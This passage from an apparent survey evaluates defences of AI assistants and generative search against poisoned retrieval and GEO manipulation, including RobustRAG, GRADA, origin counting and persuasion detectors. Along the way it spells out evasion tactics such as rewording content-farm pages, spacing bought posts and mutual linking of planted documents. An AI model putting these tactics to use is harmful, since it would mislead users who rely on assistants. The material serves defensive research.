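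$$\text{score} = \frac{na + ks}{n + k}$$

Here *n* is the number of the author's posts that have been checked, *a* is the share of those that proved reliable, *s* is the starting score, and *k* determines how slowly the starting score loses influence. If *s* is the platform's overall reputation, say 0.9, a spammer scores 0.9 from the first post and the loophole remains. The starting score should instead reflect how reliable new accounts usually are. If that is 0.4 and *k* is 10, an author with 30 checked posts, all reliable, reaches (30 + 4)/40, or 0.85.

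A spammer could first publish 30 harmless posts, which a language model could write in minutes. The rule therefore works best if the checks are difficult to pass and if one false post can lower an author's score much more than one good post raises it. Someone also has to check the posts, since an author score based on likes or followers would be another count that people can buy.

### The cost to new and small publishers

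Methods based on links treat an unknown site much like a bad one. In the AltaVista test, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no links from other sites, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero unless they were seeds. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this unimportant because such sites ranked low anyway. The problem matters more when an assistant is asked about an obscure subject, because a small site may be the only one with the answer. *CrediBench* leaves out domains with fewer than three connections by default, so many of the smallest sites never receive a prediction.

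Even an accurate classifier would do considerable harm if a search engine used it to exclude sites. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 sites are unreliable and the classifier judges 85% of each kind correctly. It would flag 85 unreliable sites and 135 reliable ones, so 61% of the flagged sites would be reliable. Lowering the flagged sites' rank slightly would do less harm, but it would also let through more pages from unreliable sites.

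Giving every unknown site a neutral score would be fairer, but it would reward a spammer for each new domain. A search engine could instead review unknown sites on request. At ten minutes per site, reviewing the 13.2 million unlinked sites in AltaVista's index would have taken 2.2 million hours, or about 1,100 people working for a year.

Language models could do some of that work, but GPT-5-mini was not good enough when Kondrup and colleagues tested it. Asked to judge domains by name, it declined to rate 20% to 40% of them. With web search, it declined only about 5% but labeled just 54% of domains correctly. Newer models may do better, especially if they read the site itself, but a spammer may have written the site's text to get a good rating.

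## Tests of defences that compare or inspect documents

Source scores are of little use against a false post on a trusted site, or a page from a site nobody has rated. Other defences compare the retrieved documents and favour claims that several of them support, or inspect each document for signs that somebody wrote it to influence an AI system. Both approaches have sharply reduced the success of attacks in laboratory tests. But comparison fails when one person produced most of the documents, and inspection can miss a false page written in an ordinary style.

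### Answering from each passage separately

A model normally reads all the retrieved passages together, so a single bad one can determine the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the software counts votes. For open questions, it counts the keywords in the answers, and the model writes a final answer from the common keywords without seeing the passages again. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. Another version combines the model's next-word predictions from the separate passages.

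Voting makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Suppose an attacker replaces one of ten passages, which leaves nine honest votes. If the correct option leads the runner-up by at least two votes, nothing in the tenth passage can change the result. Xiang and colleagues call the share of questions with this guarantee the certified accuracy. In tests of two small models with one bad passage in ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short answers.

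The tests also included attacks with false passages and hidden instructions. On short-answer questions, these attacks succeeded 37% to 97% of the time without the defence and 3% to 15% with it. When there was no attack, the defence lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Each test used only about 100 questions, and the models are now several generations old.

### Demoting the outlier

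Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use relations between documents to reorder them before the model reads them. Their method assumes that a planted document closely resembles the question, because it has to be retrieved, but does not much resemble the honest documents. It connects each pair of documents *i* and *j* with a weight:

$$w_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; s_{ij} - 0.4\,(s_{iq} + s_{jq})\right)$$

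Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two documents, and *s*ᵢq and *s*ⱼq are their similarities to the question. Suppose two honest documents have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to the question. Their connection is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.0, or 0.4. If a planted document has a similarity of 0.4 to one of them and 0.9 to the question, the result is 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.4, or −0.16. Because this is negative, the connection is zero. A calculation like PageRank then scores the ten retrieved documents, and the model receives the top five.

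The researchers planted one document per question. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo when that document contained false information:

| Question set | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, GRADA | Accuracy without attack, no defense | Accuracy without attack, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
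| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents, which may have little in common. GRADA can therefore remove a document for containing information the others lack. For the same reason, it could remove a page that corrects a widespread error.

Zheng and colleagues also tested RobustRAG's keyword version. It stopped attacks about as well as GRADA, but it lowered accuracy without an attack from 58.6% to 48.0% on Natural Questions and from 76.0% to 59.0% on MS MARCO. These losses are larger than those Xiang and colleagues found, perhaps partly because Zheng and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer.

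Planting only one document made GRADA's task much easier. Zheng and colleagues justify this by noting that several poisoned documents form a cluster of similar text, which software could merge. But a content farm can reword its pages enough to prevent merging and still keep them similar. The pages can then raise each other's scores as they would in a link farm, with similar text in place of links. Under GRADA's scoring formula, a planted document with no connections to the other nine scores 0.15/10, or 0.015. If the attacker adds a second document connected only to the first, each scores 0.015 + 0.85 × 0.1, or 0.1, which is 6.7 times as high and equal to the average for all ten documents.

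### Six posts from one buyer

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten passages about whether a lawn herbicide is safe for dogs. If four falsely say it is safe and six correctly say it isn't, a majority vote gives the right answer. With five false passages the vote is tied, and with six it gives the wrong answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, certified accuracy fell to zero when five of ten passages were malicious.

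Suppose the herbicide's seller bought all six false posts and placed them on six different sites. A vote counts them as six sources, although they all come from the seller. If the four warnings come from four separate investigations, counting origins instead of passages changes the result from 6–4 for the false claim to 4–1 against it. But if all four warnings repeat one press release, the result is 1–1, because the ten passages have only two origins.

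Agreement is useful because independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each of five independent sources is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Five copies of one source are still right only 80% of the time. A standard statistical formula covers the cases in between:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Here *n* is the number of sources and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Six sources with a correlation of 0.2 count as three independent ones, and six posts from one buyer, with a correlation of 1, count as one.

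### Estimating independence

Martinez recommends that engines compare several independent sources and look for conflicts of interest. The difficulty is that nobody labels a planted post with its real origin, so software has to infer it:

| Clue that pages share an origin | How an attacker can hide it | Honest pages it may wrongly combine |
|---|---|---|
| Shared ownership, such as the same registration details or advertising account | Use separate accounts on sites that other people own | Newspapers with one parent company but separate newsrooms |
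| Copied text | Have a language model rewrite each post | Articles that quote the same official warning |
| Publication within a few hours | Spread the posts over several weeks | Reports of the same breaking news |

These clues would catch careless campaigns. In Liu and colleagues' test, a vendor published 13 posts about an invented technique within 28 minutes. A vendor could avoid that pattern for little extra money by spacing out the posts. Details are probably harder to disguise than wording, because every post has to repeat the claim the customer paid for. If six posts give the same unusual figure and none explains where it came from, software could treat them as one source even if they share no sentences. Attackers could vary the figures, but then their posts would support one another less.

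Links can also show that pages are not independent. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who publishes a false claim on one site and cites it from another. A system that counts links would treat the citation as support, but one that traces origins would count the two pages as one source. The operator could evade this check by leaving out the link.

An attacker gets an extra vote when the software misses a connection between sources, and an honest source loses a vote if the software reports a connection that doesn't exist. For medical questions, it may be safer to treat new, unverified accounts as one origin unless there is evidence that they are separate. That would be unfair to some honest posters, but it would make each extra vote harder for an attacker to get.

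### Data voids, warnings and abstention

No method of counting votes works in a data void. If one planted page answers the question and the other nine passages are irrelevant, the false claim gets the only vote. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer is possible only if useful benign passages outnumber malicious ones.

RobustRAG's keyword rule is weakest in this situation. For short answers, it keeps a keyword whose count reaches three, or one fifth of the number of passages that produced an answer, whichever is smaller. If all ten passages produce answers, a keyword needs a count of two. If only the planted passage produces one, the threshold is 0.2, so all its keywords are kept. The lower threshold for small numbers is meant to keep the system from discarding every keyword, but it also requires less agreement when there is less evidence.

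Counting origins can show that a claim rests on little evidence, but not that it is false. An assistant could then decline to answer unless at least two independent origins support the claim. RobustRAG already lets the model respond "I don't know" to individual passages, which keeps irrelevant ones out of the count. The proposed rule would apply the same idea to the whole answer.

Such a rule would block many correct answers. Suppose 100 questions each have only one source, and 90 of those sources are right. Refusing to answer would prevent ten false answers but also block 90 true ones. For an obscure village's history, it would probably be better for the assistant to answer and warn that it found only one page, by an unknown author. For a drug dose, refusing may be justified. Assistants do not reliably give such warnings on their own. Only about a quarter of the answers that used Guerra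 and colleagues' planted pages expressed caution.

Attackers could also exploit an assistant's refusal to answer when sources disagree. A company that cannot get a false claim accepted might plant enough contradictory pages to stop the assistant from repeating a true one. When a well-supported claim conflicts with a poorly supported one, the assistant should therefore report the disagreement rather than decline to answer.

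### Detecting optimized pages

Inspecting each page avoids the problem of counting sources. Chu and colleagues trained a detector to recognize pages rewritten for GEO. They used pairs of pages in training, and the detector's score had to rise when a page had been rewritten for GEO but stay about the same when an AI had only corrected the grammar and style. The pairs were meant to stop the detector from treating all AI-written text as suspicious.

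In one test, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, found most of the optimized pages but also flagged about 81% of ordinary AI-written ones. The new detector, built to find optimized pages, achieved an F1 score of 0.944. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that are optimized with the share of optimized pages that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. In a second test, the new detector caught 250 of 281 optimized pages and wrongly flagged 3 of 281 pages that were not optimized.

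Those 281 other pages all dated from before October 2022, so they contained little AI-written text. In the main test, the published error measures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary AI-written pages, compared with about 1% of pages that people had originally written. These false flags affect how common GEO appears to be. The detector flagged 8.90% of 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. Among pages with a modification date, the share flagged rose from 7.02% for 2024 to 12.80% for 2025 and 16.36% for 2026.

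Growth in ordinary AI writing could explain much of that rise, but probably not all of it. Even if every 2026 page were AI-written, a 12% error rate would not account for the full 16.36%. However, the error rate could be higher on real pages than in the test, and only about a fifth of the pages had a usable date. Chu and colleagues present the figures as estimates and advise against using the detector to block pages automatically, since an optimized page can be accurate and useful.

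### Detecting persuasion

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for text that argues for a product instead of describing it. A language model scores each listing on five persuasion techniques: appeals to authority, social proof (such as claims that everyone is buying the product), urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. Software also checks for unnatural text and inflated relevance. The defence moves flagged listings to the bottom and records the reason, so a seller could appeal.

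The test used 1,152 attacks generated with CORE, the method that Jin and colleagues developed to move products up AI recommendations. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as customer reviews. It reduced the share of attacked items that ended up in the top three from 57% to 6.7%. It wrongly flagged only 1.2% of honest texts, but if such errors occur independently, about one in nine lists of ten honest products would contain a wrongly demoted item.

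Detection was much worse for web pages than for Amazon products. The system caught only 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks on web pages, perhaps because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch. It also caught 2.7% of rewrites that added invented statistics, so a false page with no sales language could easily get through.

Paraphrasing every listing, an older defence, blocked nearly as many CORE attacks as SCI-Defense. But it cost 4.0% of honest products their place among the first three, while SCI-Defense did this to only 0.6%. Paraphrasing did better against the simpler rewrites, including those with invented statistics. How well SCI-Defense protected an engine on its own would therefore depend on the kind of attack.

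### Training a reranker against rewritten pages

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) combine two defences. They train a reranker to place original pages and other honest pages above GEO rewrites. They also give the answering model written advice on choosing sources, which another model refined by comparing successful and failed defences. They built both parts using only 36 examples.

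The test had 616 cases covering seven rewriting methods, four of which had played no part in building the defense. Each case contained nine ordinary pages and one rewritten page. An attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. These are averages for five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Defense | Attack success | Use of honest pages, relative to answers without an attack |
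|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| Reranker and refined advice | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The reduction is impressive, particularly against methods the system had not seen. But the rewrites kept the original facts, so a successful attack did not necessarily make an answer false. The main results also omit how often the models used each page before it was rewritten. If they had used it in 30% of answers, for example, a rate of 6.2% would mean that the defense had gone beyond removing the unfair advantage and punished the owner for editing the page.

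The figure for honest pages doesn't settle this either, because it counts their total use. One honest page could disappear while the model used another more often. Martinez warns that a strict filter may penalize small publishers who legitimately promote their products, while a lenient one favors whoever can produce the most content.

### Rewarding useful edits

Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* that a platform should reward useful edits as well as penalize manipulation. In their simulation, a publisher repeatedly rewrites pages in response to the platform's defence, which the platform then updates. When the platform only warned the model about manipulation, the warning lost its effect over five rounds, and the pages accumulated unsupported claims.

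Their proposal gives each page a suspicion score, then subtracts credit for checkable facts that the rewrite makes more prominent. A rewritten page about earbuds might earn credit for highlighting battery life, weight and sweat resistance, but not for calling the product "industry-leading". The proposal caps this credit, so a publisher cannot keep gaining by adding facts. The platform then puts pages with lower scores earlier in the model's context.

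In the shopping test with a Gemini model, the proposal cut the rewritten pages' visibility by 14.4%, leaving them 2.2% more visible than before the rewriting. Removing suspicious pages cut visibility by 50.2% and left the pages 50.8% less visible than before the rewriting. The proposal was therefore much better at removing the advantage of manipulation without making the publisher's pages much less visible than they were originally.

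The platform gives credit for facts that were in the earlier version of the page, without checking whether they are true. A content farm could therefore publish false specifications first and earn credit later by making them more prominent. Checks against other websites can also be manipulated. When the attacker created a page to support the invented claims, more of those claims escaped the penalty. Outside checks would need sources that the attacker cannot control, so the platform would again have to work out which sources are independent.

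### Adaptive attackers and live engines

A defense can look strong until attackers learn how it works. The tests differ greatly in how far they allowed for this:

| Defense | Attacker who adapts to the defense | Test on a live engine |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | Covered by the proof, if few passages are malicious | No |
| GRADA | No, although some attackers knew the retriever | No |
| GEO-Flag | No, although some rewrites were made less obvious | Only to flag pages in real search results |
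| SCI-Defense | Partly, with shorter and subtler attacks | Deployed at TopCited.ai, but tested offline |
| Li and colleagues' defense | No, but it faced unfamiliar rewriting methods | No |
| Xu and colleagues' reward | Yes, with a publisher who knew the rule | No |

RobustRAG offers the strongest guarantee, because it holds even if the attacker knows the whole system. But it holds only if the attacker controls a limited number of passages, and someone who buys posts on many sites may exceed that limit. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the reward scheme helped less when the publisher was told the rule, though the scheme still did much better than a warning.

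The partial test of SCI-Defense is less encouraging. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of ordinary listings, the success rate fell from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. With the defense in place, it was still between 15% and 19%. Attackers therefore had to accept a much lower success rate to avoid detection, but the defense missed most of the weaker attacks.

A more realistic test would give attackers a fixed budget and let them choose how many posts to buy, where to place them and how to vary the wording. Researchers could run it on a private copy of a search index so no false claims reached the public. They could then compare defences by how much an attacker must spend to change an answer. This would show whether counting origins made six bought posts less valuable than six independent reports.
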